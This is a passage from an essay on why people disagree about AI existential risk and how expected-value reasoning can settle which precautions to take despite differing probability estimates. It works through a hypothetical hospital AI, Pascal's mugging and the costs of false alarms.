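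Temperament may also explain some of the disagreement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers the split between optimists and pessimists mainly a matter of mood, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics in their study met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether they were more conscientious, but didn't measure personality. Differences in moral values seem less important. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a computer-assisted analysis of what prominent figures said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that they differed mostly over causes and predictions, and over what intelligence and control are.

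AgentMa is right that new facts did little to close the gap, but the premise that AI differs from humans in ability probably explains only part of that gap. The sceptics presumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would affect their forecasts about almost any technology.

### What to do when defaults differ

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of 50. It is worth taking if

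probability of the danger × 50 > 1,

which means whenever the probability is above 2%.

A hypothetical hospital has an AI that diagnoses patients superbly, and its managers want it to decide who gets scarce beds as well, which requires moral judgement. One manager presumes that the AI's moral judgement matches its medical skill, and thinks there is a 5% chance that this judgement is seriously flawed. Another presumes no such match and puts the chance at 60%. A review by an ethics committee would cost 1, and flawed decisions would cost 50. Both managers should pay for the review, since it saves 2.5 on average by the first one's estimate and 30 by the second's.

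The two managers would disagree about a more expensive precaution. If keeping the AI out of these decisions altogether costs 10, it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%, so the second manager would do it and the first would not. The threshold also rises if the precaution is unreliable. A review that costs 1 but catches only one flaw in ten has the same 20% threshold.

The same reasoning could lead the two groups in the institute's study to agree on precautions, but only if the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of preventing it. At a probability of 0.12%, the loss must be more than about 830 times the cost. Many people would say extinction easily meets this condition. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance are both "too damn high", so policy should be the same for either.

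*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide uncertainty that decision-makers need to know about. Suppose one side of a die has a star, three more might, and the other two don't. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, but it could be as high as 4 in 6. A precaution that is worth taking only when the chance is above 50% would be justified only if all three unknown sides had stars. It may then be best to look at those sides first, which for AI means funding research and tests.

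*Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be low, and criticises an editorial in *Nature* for dismissing leading AI scientists' warnings as fearmongering. But taking a danger seriously can require few resources, and this argument supports studying the danger much more strongly than it supports halting AI development.

A large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades someone to hand over their money by promising an astronomically large reward. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests some protection against it. Before acting on a tiny probability, people should be confident that it is not even lower, and should look for other dangers with an equal or greater expected loss. Money for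 precautions might do more good if spent on preventing pandemics, for example.

Hanson's objection was about false alarms. He thought it worthwhile for perhaps a hundred people to watch for problems with AI, but expected most early work to be wasted because nobody yet knew what the dangerous systems would look like. He also feared that enthusiastic supporters would predict doom more confidently than the researchers did, and that the public would stop listening when those predictions failed.

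That last cost can be larger than the cost of the precaution itself. Suppose a false alarm reduces the chance that people heed the next warning from 80% to 40%, and there is a 10% chance of a later danger that would cause a loss of 50. The false alarm then adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.1 × 50 = 2. The first precaution is now worth taking only if the danger is more than about 6% likely, instead of 2%. Repeating the precaution every year for fifty years (at 1 per year) would bring its total cost to 50, so a 2% risk spread over the whole period would no longer justify it.

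These are good reasons to choose precautions carefully, but they don't favour one default. People who wrongly presume that AI resembles an employee may rely on controls that work because employees need a salary and fear prison. Those who wrongly presume that it is alien and immensely powerful may give up useful medicine, or pass laws that leave a few companies in control of AI. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in AI's enormous power also encourages competitors to race for it. A race between countries would be much harder to stop than an unnecessary review at the hospital, which can be cancelled next year.
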